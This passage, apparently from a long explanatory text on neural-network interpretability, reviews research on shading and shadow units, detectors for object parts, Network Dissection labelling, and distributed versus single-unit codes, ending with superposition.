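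Little is known about how the network uses these units. The researchers published detailed studies of the curve and high-low frequency units, but not of this family. Brightness gradients could help later layers find curved surfaces, highlights or the boundaries of objects. But a gradient can also come from the soft edge of a shadow, a sky that gets paler towards the horizon, or a dog's coat that fades from black to tan. One could test whether the units distinguish shading on curved surfaces from other gradients by comparing their responses to rendered balls and to flat surfaces painted with similar gradients. Tracing which later units they affect would help show how the network uses them.

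### A bar detector that measures curvature

A unit can also help a network work out three-dimensional shape without looking like a shading detector. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a small network to determine the curvature of simple surfaces from shaded images. Its hidden units, which lie between input and output, developed receptive fields like those of visual cortex cells that researchers usually regarded as edge or bar detectors.

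A simple calculation shows how this is possible. A matte surface looks brightest where it faces the light, and its brightness falls with the cosine of the angle by which it turns away. If a cylinder of radius r is lit from the viewer's direction, its brightness at a distance x from the middle is

L = 100 √(1 − x²/r²),

with 100 as the brightness at the middle. The table applies the bar filter (−1, 2, −1) to the brightness at x = −6, 0 and 6.

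| Surface | Brightness at the three points | Filter output |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinder, radius 10 | 80, 100, 80 | 40 |
| Cylinder, radius 20 | 95.4, 100, 95.4 | 9.2 |
| Flat and evenly coloured | 100, 100, 100 | 0 |
| Flat with a pale stripe | 80, 100, 80 | 40 |

An experimenter who tested this filter with drawn bars would call it a bar detector. But if the next layer converts its output into an estimate of curvature, the network uses it to measure curvature. So the stimulus a unit prefers need not reveal what the network uses it for. Lehky and Sejnowski therefore argue that one must also know a unit's projective field, meaning the later units it influences and how it influences them.

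The striped filters in a classifier's first layer could therefore help detect three-dimensional shape as well as outlines. This experiment can't show that they do, because the 1988 network was trained on the correct curvatures, while a classifier is trained only on class labels.

The output also doesn't distinguish a flat surface with a pale stripe from the tighter cylinder, as the last row of the table shows. According to Koenderink et al. (2012), nearly all mathematical work on shape from shading assumes smooth, opaque objects with uniform surfaces. This avoids the problem, because every change in brightness then comes from shape and lighting. Photographs of dogs with patches and stripes don't meet that condition.

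Judging shape from shading also doesn't require knowing exactly where the light comes from. *Curvature Fields from Shading Fields* starts from the observation that people perceive shape from shading without perceiving the lighting precisely. Its model calculates a measure of curvature separately in each receptive field, using mathematical relations between shading and shape that hold under different lighting. Even strong evidence that a classifier uses shading would therefore leave open whether it represents the light.

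### Solid shapes in the monkey brain and in AlexNet

In *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision*, Srinath, Emonds and colleagues (2021) provide the most direct evidence that a classifier's units respond to solid form. They studied area V4, an intermediate stage in the part of the monkey brain that processes objects, and then ran almost the same experiment on AlexNet.

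For each neuron, a program began with 80 random shapes made of joined limbs, some matte and some polished. It measured the neuron's response to each shape and made altered copies, mostly of the shapes that had produced the strongest responses. Repeating this over several generations led towards the shapes that the neuron responded to most strongly. In each generation, the program also showed some of the most effective shapes in four versions with the same outline, two solid (matte and polished) and two flat (bright and dark).

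Srinath and colleagues scored each neuron's preference for solid shapes as

SP = (S − F) / max(S, F),

where S is its total response to the solid shapes and F its total response to the flat ones. They used whichever solid version and whichever flat version produced the stronger response on average. A neuron that responds only to solid shapes scores 1, one that responds equally to both scores 0, and one that responds only to flat shapes scores −1. One example neuron scored 0.568, so its total response to flat shapes was 43% of its response to solid ones.

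Of 143 neurons, 94 (65.7%) scored above zero. A neuron might score above zero only because it prefers the contrast or fine detail that shading adds, so Srinath and colleagues ran further tests on neurons that preferred solid shapes. The average score was 0.26 for 11 neurons when they varied the contrast, and 0.21 for 11 neurons when they used random-dot stereograms, in which the shape is visible only through differences between the two eyes' views. They also rendered shapes as if made of chrome or glass, which removes ordinary shading. Of 25 neurons tested this way, 20 still responded more to their originally preferred shape than to their least preferred one.

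In AlexNet, the units whose responses correlated best with those of V4 neurons were in the third layer. Running the same kind of search on that layer for 20 generations gave usable results for 376 of its 384 units. Their average score was 0.15, well above what chance would explain. One unit, for example, responded almost exclusively to solid shapes. Srinath and colleagues find these results surprising because labelling photographs doesn't obviously require information about three-dimensional shape.

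The average preference is modest, however. A unit that scores 0.15 responds 85% as strongly to flat shapes as to solid ones. The paper's contrast and stereogram tests were done on neurons, and a stereogram can't test whether AlexNet responds to depth because the network receives only one image at a time. A unit could also score above zero if it responded to brightness gradients or highlights inside an outline, whatever they were part of.

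*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* found many AlexNet units, mostly in the middle and deeper layers, that respond to the curvature of flat outlines as V4 neurons do. An object's outline is evidence of its solid shape, and most of the V4 neurons responded similarly to the solid and flat versions of a shape.

The solid shapes in the main experiment were lit from the viewer's direction and stood on a plain grey background, so the results don't show whether AlexNet detects the direction of light or recognises shadows on the ground. Srinath and colleagues call the match between V4 and a single network preliminary.

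### Shadows in newer models

Few published studies, even from 2025 and 2026, appear to test whether ordinary classifiers encode cast shadows or the direction of light. A test for shadows could use pairs of images in which the same dark area is either a shadow or a darker surface. Researchers could train a probe to tell the two apart from a layer's activations, and the probe would have to work on new scenes. They could then use ablation to test whether the network uses this information.

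Recent shadow detectors are trained with much more guidance than classifiers are. The training images in *Cast and Attached Shadow Detection via Iterative Light and Geometry Reasoning* (2025) come with maps of which way each surface faces, an estimated direction of light, and masks that mark cast and attached shadows separately. Attached shadows are the parts of an object that face away from the light. Labelling every shadow pixel this way is laborious, so the annotators marked the two types only for foreground objects.

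Morita and colleagues tested vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. They used 458 real scenes, each photographed with and without an object. Dividing one photograph by the other, pixel by pixel, gives a ratio for how much the shadow darkens the background, so they could remove the shadow or put it back. For the wall in the earlier example, the ratio would be 40/80, or 0.5. To make a shadow that didn't fit the lighting, they mirrored the object and its shadow together and left the background unchanged.

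Gemini-3.1-pro scored highest of the 21 models on all three tasks below. The human scores come from three master's students, who each answered questions about 80 scenes per task.

| Task | Guessing | Gemini-3.1-pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the visible shadow point left or right? | 50% | 92.4% | 97.6% |
| Would the missing shadow point left, down or right? | 33.3% | 50.8% | 85.7% |
| Which of two images has the correct shadow? | 50% | 63.0% | 90.9% |

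A model can answer the first question by finding a dark area next to the object, but the other two require it to relate the shadow to the rest of the scene. Most models did little better than guessing on the last task, and prompting them to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. Success at locating shadows is therefore poor evidence that a model has information about the light. But these results don't transfer directly to classifiers, because a vision-language model's answer also depends on the parts that process language, which might fail to use information in its visual layers.

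Morita and colleagues had an image generator draw the missing shadow in a scene and a vision-language model read the shadow's direction. The answers were more accurate than when the vision-language model judged the scene without the generator.

*PractiLight* (2025) looks for lighting information inside diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps. It generates scenes under two lighting conditions and copies activations from different types of layers in one version into the other. The results suggest that information about how light travels through the scene lies mainly in the self-attention layers, where each part of an image can draw on any other part. Early in denoising, regions showing reflections drew on the relevant light sources, and later they drew more on regions with similar content.

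A feature active on shadows or reflections might still have little effect on the picture. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) tests features in the image generator FLUX.1 by strengthening or suppressing them and examining the finished images. For prompts such as "a white stop sign", the unmodified generator produced the requested colour 36.2% of the time. Suppressing a feature active on red regions raised this to 56.2%, and also suppressing three related features raised it to 82.1%. The same method could test whether suppressing a supposed shadow feature removes shadows or only lightens dark areas.

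Even a clear shadow feature in a generator wouldn't show that classifiers have one, because the two are trained to do different things. A generator has to reproduce the shadows in its training images, while a classifier only has to produce the right label, which is the same for a dog in the shade and a dog in the sun. Training a classifier therefore favors responses that stay the same when the lighting changes. The classifier might achieve this by separating the lighting from the surface, but it could also rely on patterns that lighting hardly affects. Shadows are directly relevant to a few ImageNet classes, such as sundials, but a unit that responds to any dark wedge on a round dial might be enough to recognize a sundial.

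## How many units match parts that people have names for?

Some of InceptionV1's units seem to detect floppy ears, snouts or wheels, but a few good examples don't show how common such units are. Counting them requires photographs in which people have marked the parts, and a rule for deciding when a unit matches a part.

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) counted the units in AlexNet that match named parts. They used PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs with hand-drawn outlines of object parts. They merged labels such as "front left wheel" and "back left wheel" and dropped parts that were tiny or rare, which left 105 parts, such as cat ears and car doors, from 16 kinds of object. Their AlexNet had learned first to label ImageNet photographs and then to detect 20 kinds of object, without any part labels.

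### Turning a unit into a part detector

A unit produces a grid of activations rather than an outline of a part, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues treated each local peak in the grid as a detection. In layer 5, the last convolutional layer, the receptive field for a peak covers most of the object, which is far too large an area to locate a small part such as an ear. They therefore trained a regression for each pair of unit and part to predict a box around the part from the peak's position and the nine activations at and around it.

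A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least 40% of the area the two cover together. If the boxes are the same size, at least about 57% of each must lie inside the other.

A single unit may respond only to some versions of a part, such as wheels seen from the side. The researchers therefore also used a genetic algorithm to search for the combination of units that detected each part best. The algorithm started with 200 random selections of units, then recombined and randomly altered the better ones over 100 generations.

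They measured success by average precision. To calculate it, one ranks all detections by activation and works down the list. Precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the part's instances found so far. Average precision is essentially the mean of the precision values at which each instance turns up, with zero for any instance that never does. Suppose the photographs contain three ears and a unit makes four detections:

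| Detection, strongest first | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 33% |
| 2 | No | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | No | 50% | 67% |

The unit doesn't detect the third ear, so its average precision is (100% + 67% + 0%) / 3 = 56%. A low score can mean that a unit misses many ears or that it responds just as strongly to other things.

The test conditions favoured the network. The photographs came from its training set, and the researchers cropped them to the object, so the background could cause few false alarms.

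### A third of the parts

With the best combination of layer 5 units, 34 of the 105 parts reached an average precision above 30%, a threshold that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call generous. For 71 parts, the units found more than half of the instances, but they also responded often to other regions, so many of these combinations are poor detectors.

Detection generally improves with depth. The table gives the average precision of the best combination in each layer.

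| Part | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's head | 16.8% | 21.2% | 36.6% | 45.6% | 59.1% |
| Cat's ear | 2.5% | 4.7% | 10.6% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Cat's eye | 0.6% | 12.0% | 10.8% | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| Mean of all 105 parts | 9.6% | 14.4% | 19.1% | 21.1% | 24.2% |

Detection of cat heads exceeds the threshold from layer 3 onwards. Detection of ears improves steadily from layer to layer but never reaches it. Layer 2 detects eyes best, perhaps because an eye in a picture of a whole cat is little more than a small round spot, which suits a unit with a small receptive field. For dogs, the best combination found up to 80% of the heads. Dog tails were harder to fit with a bounding box because their size and proportions vary so much.

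Larger parts generally scored higher. The correlation between a part's average precision and the share of the object it covers was 0.7. Bicycle wheels and people's heads were exceptions, scoring around 60% although they cover only about a fifth of the object.

Part of the advantage of large parts probably comes from the regression. The best single unit in layer 1 scored 73.0% for bottle bodies, 48.7% for horse torsos and 43.1% for cow torsos. A layer 1 unit covers 11 pixels and responds to an edge or a colour, so it can't recognise a torso. Without the regression, layer 1 units scored zero for the torsos. The regression had evidently learned where a torso usually lies in a picture cropped to the animal. A large part can therefore pass the 30% threshold even if no unit responds specifically to it, so the count of 34 may be too high. The rise from 16.8% to 59.1% for cat heads is better evidence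 that units detect parts, because the regression was available in every layer.

Even in layer 5, the best single units averaged only 6.1% without the regression, compared with 19.0% with it. Choosing good combinations raised the average to 24.2%, but using all 256 units together lowered it to 9.2%, because units unrelated to the part added false alarms.

The training task also made a difference. In layer 5, an AlexNet trained only to label ImageNet photographs averaged 23.2%, almost as much as the version trained to detect objects, while one trained to recognise scenes averaged 18.1%. Labels for whole objects are apparently enough to produce most of the match with parts.

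### What people see in the strongest images

PASCAL-Part leaves out many parts, such as the door handles of cars, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also asked people what the layer 5 units responded to. For each unit and each kind of object, an annotator saw the ten pictures of that object that activated the unit most, with the active regions highlighted. If at least seven of the ten regions showed the same thing, the annotator named it. The two annotators agreed on the type of answer in 79% of the cases they both judged.

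On average, for each kind of object, 7% of the units (18 of 256) tracked a named part and 3% tracked a background such as grass or road. Another 10% tracked something else, often a colour, a texture, a piece of a part or several parts together. For 78% of the units, the annotators found nothing in common among the pictures.

The share of units that track a part of at least one kind of object is probably well above 7%, because a unit can match a part of one kind and not another. A unit that responds to wheels, for example, can match a part of cars but has nothing to respond to in photographs of cats. With 18 matches for each of 16 kinds of object, there were about 288 matches in all, more than the number of units, although some units matched parts of several kinds.

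One unit responded to wheels in photographs of cars, legs in photographs of cows and paws in photographs of cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that it may respond to something more general that people don't notice. For example, all three parts touch the ground at the bottom of the object, though further tests would be needed to show whether that affects the unit's response.

The annotators found units for 59 of the parts labelled in PASCAL-Part, compared with the 34 that passed the test of average precision. They also found units for 29 parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't label, including dogs' foreheads. The annotators' count is higher because they judged only the ten strongest responses to each kind of object. If those ten fall on wheels, the unit counts as a wheel unit even if its next thousand responses fall on headlights and bumpers. Average precision is lower when a unit responds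 to other parts, when it misses wheels, or when the box is in the wrong place. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers overestimated how well units match parts because they looked at only a few strong responses.

The choice of words also affects the count. Ten of the 34 parts that passed the stricter test were missing from the annotators' list. Four were animal torsos, for which the annotators preferred words such as "belly" and "back". Another four were sides of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus, which aren't really parts.

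### The units that matter most for a class

A network might have few units that track parts and still depend on them heavily. To find out, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set each layer 5 unit to zero in turn and measured how much the score for the correct class fell:

δ_j = average of (s − s_j).

Here s is the normal score for a photograph of the class, and s_j is the photograph's score without unit j. A unit counted as important if δ_j was more than twice the standard deviation over all 256 units.

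On average, 9 units were important for each class. The average class score was 69.2. Removing all 9 important units lowered it by 48.6 points, while removing the roughly 247 others lowered it by 28.8. Annotators judged that 40% of the important units tracked a named part, 4% a background, 30% something else (mostly pieces or groups of parts), and 18% nothing identifiable.

About 4 of the 18 units that tracked a part of an object were important for recognising the object, compared with about 5 of the other 238. The 40% figure for important units still relies on annotators judging the strongest images, which tends to overstate the match. But this can't easily explain why the figure is so much higher than for units in general.

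The researchers also blacked out one part at a time in the photographs and measured the same fall in score. The parts whose removal did the most damage also tended to be the ones that the units detected best, with a correlation of 0.65. They take this as confirmation that networks learn the parts that are useful for recognition. But blacking out a large part removes more of the picture, and the correlation between damage and size was 0.87. One can allow for size with the standard formula for a partial correlation:

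(0.65 − 0.70 × 0.87) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.87²)) ≈ 0.12.

Size therefore accounts for nearly all of the relationship, and the ablation of units is the stronger evidence that the network uses parts.

The important units for cats were mostly on the head. Earlier researchers had found that heads were also the most useful parts of cats and dogs for a method based on hand-designed summaries of edge directions. Torsos mattered much more for horses and cows than for cats and dogs. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that this is because dogs' torsos vary considerably with breed and size, and because photographs of pets are often close-ups that leave out the body.

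### Matching units to a vocabulary

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared units with a much wider range of concepts. Their image collection, Broden, has labels for 1,197 concepts, including 584 objects, 234 parts, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so researchers can check whether a unit responds where the concept appears in the image.

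For each unit, the method finds the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the collection. It enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks the regions above that level. It then compares the marked regions M with the regions L that carry a concept's label, using the intersection over union:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|.

The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions and the denominator is the number in either, each summed over all images with labels of the relevant kind. The unit gets the label with the highest score if that score is above 0.04.

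That cut-off is low. If the marked and labelled regions have the same total area, an overlap of 8% is enough. But the cut-off couldn't be much higher, because the method marks so little of each image. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and a unit marks 0.5%, all in the right places, the score is only 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. Scores are also low for rare, small parts, because a unit marks more pixels than the part covers. If dogs' ears covered 0.01% of the pixels, a unit that marked every one of them would score at most 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 and get no label for ears.

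*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives counts by layer for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The counts include only units for which people could agree on a description. The last column shows how often people accepted the automatic label as a description of most of a unit's top images.

| Layer | Units in the layer | Colour or texture | Part | Object | Label accepted |
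|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 55 | 0 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 98 | 0 | 22 | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 108 | 13 | 109 | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 91 | 17 | 127 | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 35 | 16 | 114 | 71% |

Colours and textures dominate the first two layers. Part units appear in layer 3 but remain rare. In layer 5, 6% of units match parts and 45% match objects. The balance may differ in a classifier trained to recognise objects rather than scenes, since a scene contains many whole objects that help identify it. Networks trained on tasks without human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture units and few object units.

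Bau and colleagues mixed the 256 units of layer 5 with a random rotation, which preserves all the information in the layer. The number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so having many concepts to choose from doesn't fully explain the matches. Training aligns some concepts with single units, although a concept can also be spread over several.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) later found a similar pattern in VGG-16, again trained on scenes. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, they used a segmentation network instead of hand-drawn labels. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 parts. Two layers earlier, units matched 25 parts, the most of any layer, but only 28 kinds of object.

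They also removed units to see which ones the network needed. The four most important units for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered accuracy at separating ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. For the average class, removing the 20 most important units lowered accuracy to 53.0%, close to the 50% that guessing would give, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. The units that were important for many classes also tended to match concepts best. As in AlexNet, accuracy on each class depends largely on a small group of units, many of which have recognisable meanings.

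A useful match can still be far from exact. Unit 150 in this network got the label "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. Used alone to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes, it had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on everything else) of 85.6%. In a typical thousand ImageNet photographs, 2 show airplanes. If the unit was equally accurate on both groups, it would respond above the threshold to about 1.7 of those 2 and about 144 of the other 998, so only about 1 in 85 of the photographs it picked out would show an airplane.

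### When the best available word is wrong

Network Dissection can give a unit only the labels in its collection. If a unit responds to something that isn't on the list, it gets either no label or the label of something that overlaps with what it detects. The researchers who catalogued InceptionV1's early layers cite unit 372 in mixed3b, whose best match was "cat" but which appears to detect whiskers pointing left. Whiskers lie within the outlines of cats, so a whisker unit overlaps with cats even if it ignores the rest of the animal. Other units in the same layer looked like curve or boundary detectors but weakly matched objects that such an early layer probably couldn't recognise.

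People accepted only 59% of Network Dissection's object labels in AlexNet's second layer, which casts doubt on the 22 object units it found there. It labelled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people had written "windows". Such errors can make a unit seem more or less advanced than it is.

A unit's label can change with further training even though the unit still responds to similar shapes, textures or colours. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes. A unit that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls, and two other dog units came to respond to horses and cows. Of the 117 units whose labels changed, 47 kept a preference for similar shapes, 31 for similar textures and 18 for similar colours, while only 13 moved to a similar kind of object. A white dog and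 a waterfall can both appear as a pale, streaky region, so "dog" may have been a poor description of the pattern that the unit detected.

### Labels without a fixed list

Newer methods try to avoid a fixed vocabulary. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) traces their development from Network Dissection, through logical combinations of concepts, to labels from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It describes these methods as useful in practice but lacking a rigorous theory.

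*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose labels for a unit and an image generator to test them. The method starts with ten ImageNet classes, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. The language model proposes a new concept, the generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures is the concept's score. The language model then receives the scores and proposes another concept. After ten rounds, it suggests a broader concept that covers the three with the highest scores. In one case, the initial label was "pool table", but the unit responded more strongly to "weightlifting".

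On average, 25% of the concepts that LINE found were missing from the predefined vocabularies. In the last layer before the class scores in a ResNet-50, an image of the concept LINE chose for a unit activated that unit more than a control image did 97% of the time, compared with 85% to 88% for three earlier methods. Fixed lists evidently miss many good descriptions. But the comparison used generated images, and it favours LINE, which chooses its labels by how strongly such images activate the unit.

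Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured how closely a unit's activations followed the similarity between images and its label. For the same ResNet-50 units, the average correlation was only about 0.08, though this was still higher than for the other methods. A low correlation is partly expected when most images have nothing to do with the label. But a concept can reliably activate a unit and still explain little of how the unit responds to ordinary photographs. Similarly, units in 2016 could look like part detectors in their top ten images but do poorly on the whole collection. The main experiments cover only deep layers, so they provide little evidence about where part detectors first appear.

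Researchers can make a unit's label more precise by looking at images that resemble the unit's top images but don't activate it. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) use such images both to generate candidate labels and to choose between them, and report that they are a powerful but underused aid. For example, if the whisker unit stayed inactive on photographs of cats with their whiskers out of view, "cat" would be a poor label for it.

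*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested the scores that researchers use to judge which labels are better. The test made massive changes to the data recording which images contain a concept. A sound score should change a great deal in response, but many common ones did not. This makes it hard to compare percentages of "interpretable" units from studies that use different scores.

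### Describing units without naming parts

Researchers can also describe units by measurable properties of the image, which avoids the bias towards objects and parts. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) does this for four convolutional networks trained on photographs of crops, weeds, flowers and plant diseases. The researchers cut patches of 20 by 20 pixels, most of which showed only background, from the corners and centre of each photograph. They enlarged the patches to the networks' input size and measured properties such as edge strength and texture.

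For each selected unit, a program looked for a rule that separated patches with strong activations from patches with weak ones, such as a certain range of edge strength. Dalal and colleagues then tested the rule on new patches. They accepted it if the difference in activation was statistically significant and Cliff's delta was at least 0.33. Cliff's delta is the chance that a patch that fits the rule activates the unit more strongly than one that doesn't, minus the chance that it activates the unit less strongly. Without ties, a delta of 0.33 means that the patch that fits the rule produces the stronger activation about two times in three.

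Of 48,013 pairs of a unit and a type of property, 13,164 (27.4%) passed. The average pass rate was 40.2% in middle layers, 26.9% in later ones and 12.0% in the deepest. Rules about edges passed most often, at 64.5%, followed by rules based on Gabor filters, at 60.9%.

These figures are only limited evidence that middle layers detect edges and textures. An AI model, Claude Sonnet, chose which properties to test in which layers, and it assigned edges and Gabor filters only to the middle ones. We therefore can't tell how much of their high scores is due to depth. Tamura features, which measure aspects of texture such as coarseness and contrast, allow a fairer comparison because the researchers tested them at all three depths. Their rate fell from 55.2% to 46.6% and then 33.6%.

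That decline fits with the rise of part and object units in deeper layers, but it may also occur because enlarged scraps of background give deep units little to respond to. The rules contained no named parts, so the study can't show whether any of the units would have matched a leaf or a stem better than a texture. Dalal and colleagues also didn't remove or alter any of the properties to see whether the networks' predictions depended on them.

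## Is a feature held by one unit or spread over many?

In a local code, each feature has its own unit. In a distributed code, each feature is a pattern of activation across many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many features. Counting the units that track named parts therefore misses any part that a layer represents across several units.

### Three features in two units

A layer's activations at one position can be treated as a vector with one coordinate per unit, and a feature as a direction. Suppose a layer has two units, neither followed by a ReLU, and has to store three features: an ear, a wheel and a leaf. A local code, which gives each feature its own unit, would need three units, but two are enough if the features have directions 120 degrees apart.

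| What is present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Ear reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wheel | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Leaf | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Ear and wheel | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 responds equally to ears and wheels, so its top images are a mixture of both. But the next layer can recover the ear by computing 0.87 × unit 1 + 0.5 × unit 2, which gives the last column. Any two of the three directions have a cosine similarity of −0.5, so a wheel or a leaf on its own gives an ear reading of −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. The interference causes errors only when features appear together. When an ear and a wheel are both present, each reading is halved, and when all three features are present, every reading is zero.

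A unit can also respond to unrelated features that don't interfere with each other. If two units store only ears and wheels, along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the first unit responds equally to both. The directions are perpendicular, so the next layer can recover each feature exactly. Mixed responses in a unit therefore don't prove that a layer stores more features than it has units.

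### Are single units special?

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared single units with random directions in a layer's space of activations. For a layer's activations φ(x) and a list of random weights v, they looked for the images x with the largest values of φ(x) · v. Setting one weight to 1 and the others to 0 gives the top images for a single unit. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one unit's top images shared a round stroke at the bottom, while those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs for single units and for random directions also seemed to belong together. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the layer's whole space of activations, rather than its individual units, contains the meaningful information.

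They judged this by eye from a few top images. The random rotation of AlexNet's layer 5, which cut the number of concepts that had a matching unit by 80%, is a stricter test because it scores each direction on a whole labelled collection. An example from Zhou and colleagues helps explain the disagreement. After the rotation, the top images for the best head detector still looked highly consistent, but the detector overlapped less with the labelled heads across the collection than the original unit did.

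The rotation barely changed how accurately the network recognised scenes. After Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. They also found that an AlexNet with batch normalisation matched far fewer concepts than the standard version, although it was about as accurate. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the representation so that its features no longer line up with single units. Two networks could therefore represent much the same things and still differ greatly in how many units have a recognisable meaning.

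Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much is lost by looking at one unit at a time. They used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and the labelled images from Network Dissection. For each concept, they first found the single unit whose strongest activations best covered the labelled pixels. They then trained a weighted combination of all the units in the layer to mark the same pixels:

M = σ(Σ w_k · [A_k > T_k]).

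A_k is the activation of unit k, and T_k is its threshold from Network Dissection. The bracket is 1 when A_k is above T_k and 0 otherwise, w_k is the learned weight, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. They trained similar combinations to decide whether an image contained the concept at all. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit on new images.

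| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Deciding whether an image contains it | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

These shares alone are weak evidence for a distributed code. A combination can give all its weight to one unit, so it should score below the best single unit only when training goes wrong. The combinations that scored lower were mostly for concepts with few examples or very small objects. The size of the improvement is more informative. In networks trained with labels, combinations typically scored two to four times as high as single units at marking a concept's pixels.

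A few units were often enough. In layer 5, accuracy at marking pixels peaked with about 8 units for parts and 16 for whole objects. With more units, accuracy fell for parts, probably because the extra weights made training less stable. The earlier search for combinations of units that detect parts also did worse with all 256 units than with a selection of them.

Individual units also responded to several concepts. Unit 66 in layer 5, for example, responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. These torsos look more like a single category without a common name than a mixture of unrelated things.

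### The case for reading single units

After thousands of hours of study, Olah and colleagues believe that most of InceptionV1's units, or in some cases weighted combinations of units, are understandable. Their best example is the curve units. Photographs that activate these units moderately tend to show less perfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle, so the evidence that the units detect curves doesn't come only from the images that activate them most. Later units that take input from the curve units detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as expected if the curve units supply information about curves.

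These arguments use the connections between layers, which Szegedy and colleagues didn't examine. A random mixture of units could have coherent top images, but its incoming weights would combine many unrelated patterns. The ReLU also sets single units apart from mixtures, as it does in the first layer.

The two views are compatible, because a concept can have a few units that are interpretable on their own and still depend on others for accurate detection. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction, which may or may not coincide with a single unit. Fong and Vedaldi found that the units that best detect a concept on their own tend to receive larger weights when units are combined to detect it. In layer 5, this correlation was statistically significant for 82% of concepts.

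### Cats, cars and superposition

Researchers call units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. One example is unit 55 in InceptionV1's mixed4e layer, which responds to cats and the fronts of cars. Its optimised images contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than something common to all three, so Olah and colleagues reject the explanation that it responds to a property of cat faces and cars that people overlook. Such a property may explain the AlexNet unit that responds to wheels, legs and paws. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had earlier described a unit in a later, fully connected layer whose optimised image combined a yellow dog with a bathtub.

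A unit is polysemantic if it responds to things with no obvious connection, such as cats and cars. A unit that responds to dog heads facing either way isn't polysemantic, even though the images vary, because both are cases of one thing.

Olah and colleagues traced how one such mixture arises. Layer mixed4c contains a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no comparable car unit, and the mixed4c unit connects to several units there that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs in mixed4c, so the mixture can't result from an inability to tell them apart.

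They call this superposition and suggest that it saves units. If cars and dogs rarely appear at the same position, later layers can use the other units to distinguish them. A large layer also has far more room for such sharing than the two-unit example. A layer of 500 units has only 500 mutually perpendicular directions, but two random directions typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 1/√500 ≈ 0.045. The layer can therefore hold many more than 500 directions with little interference between any two.

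*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows that training can produce this arrangement. Its small networks compress a list of features f into a few units and then try to recover it:

x = Wf, f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b).

In one experiment, networks had two units in which to store five features of differing importance. When all the features were usually active, training gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser (each absent from more of the examples), the networks stored more of them.

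With five directions spaced evenly at 72 degrees, neighbouring features have a cosine similarity of 0.31. This interference is positive, so the ReLU alone can't remove it. Setting the constant b to −0.31 removes it, but also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69 unless the weights grow to compensate.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) emphasises that superposition requires sparse features and some tolerance for error, and that frequent features may need cleaner directions. That could explain why cars share units with dogs in InceptionV1. Dog features are probably active much more often than car features, because so many ImageNet classes are dog breeds. But the toy networks were trained to reproduce their inputs, while a classifier can discard any feature that doesn't help it predict the labels.

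### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

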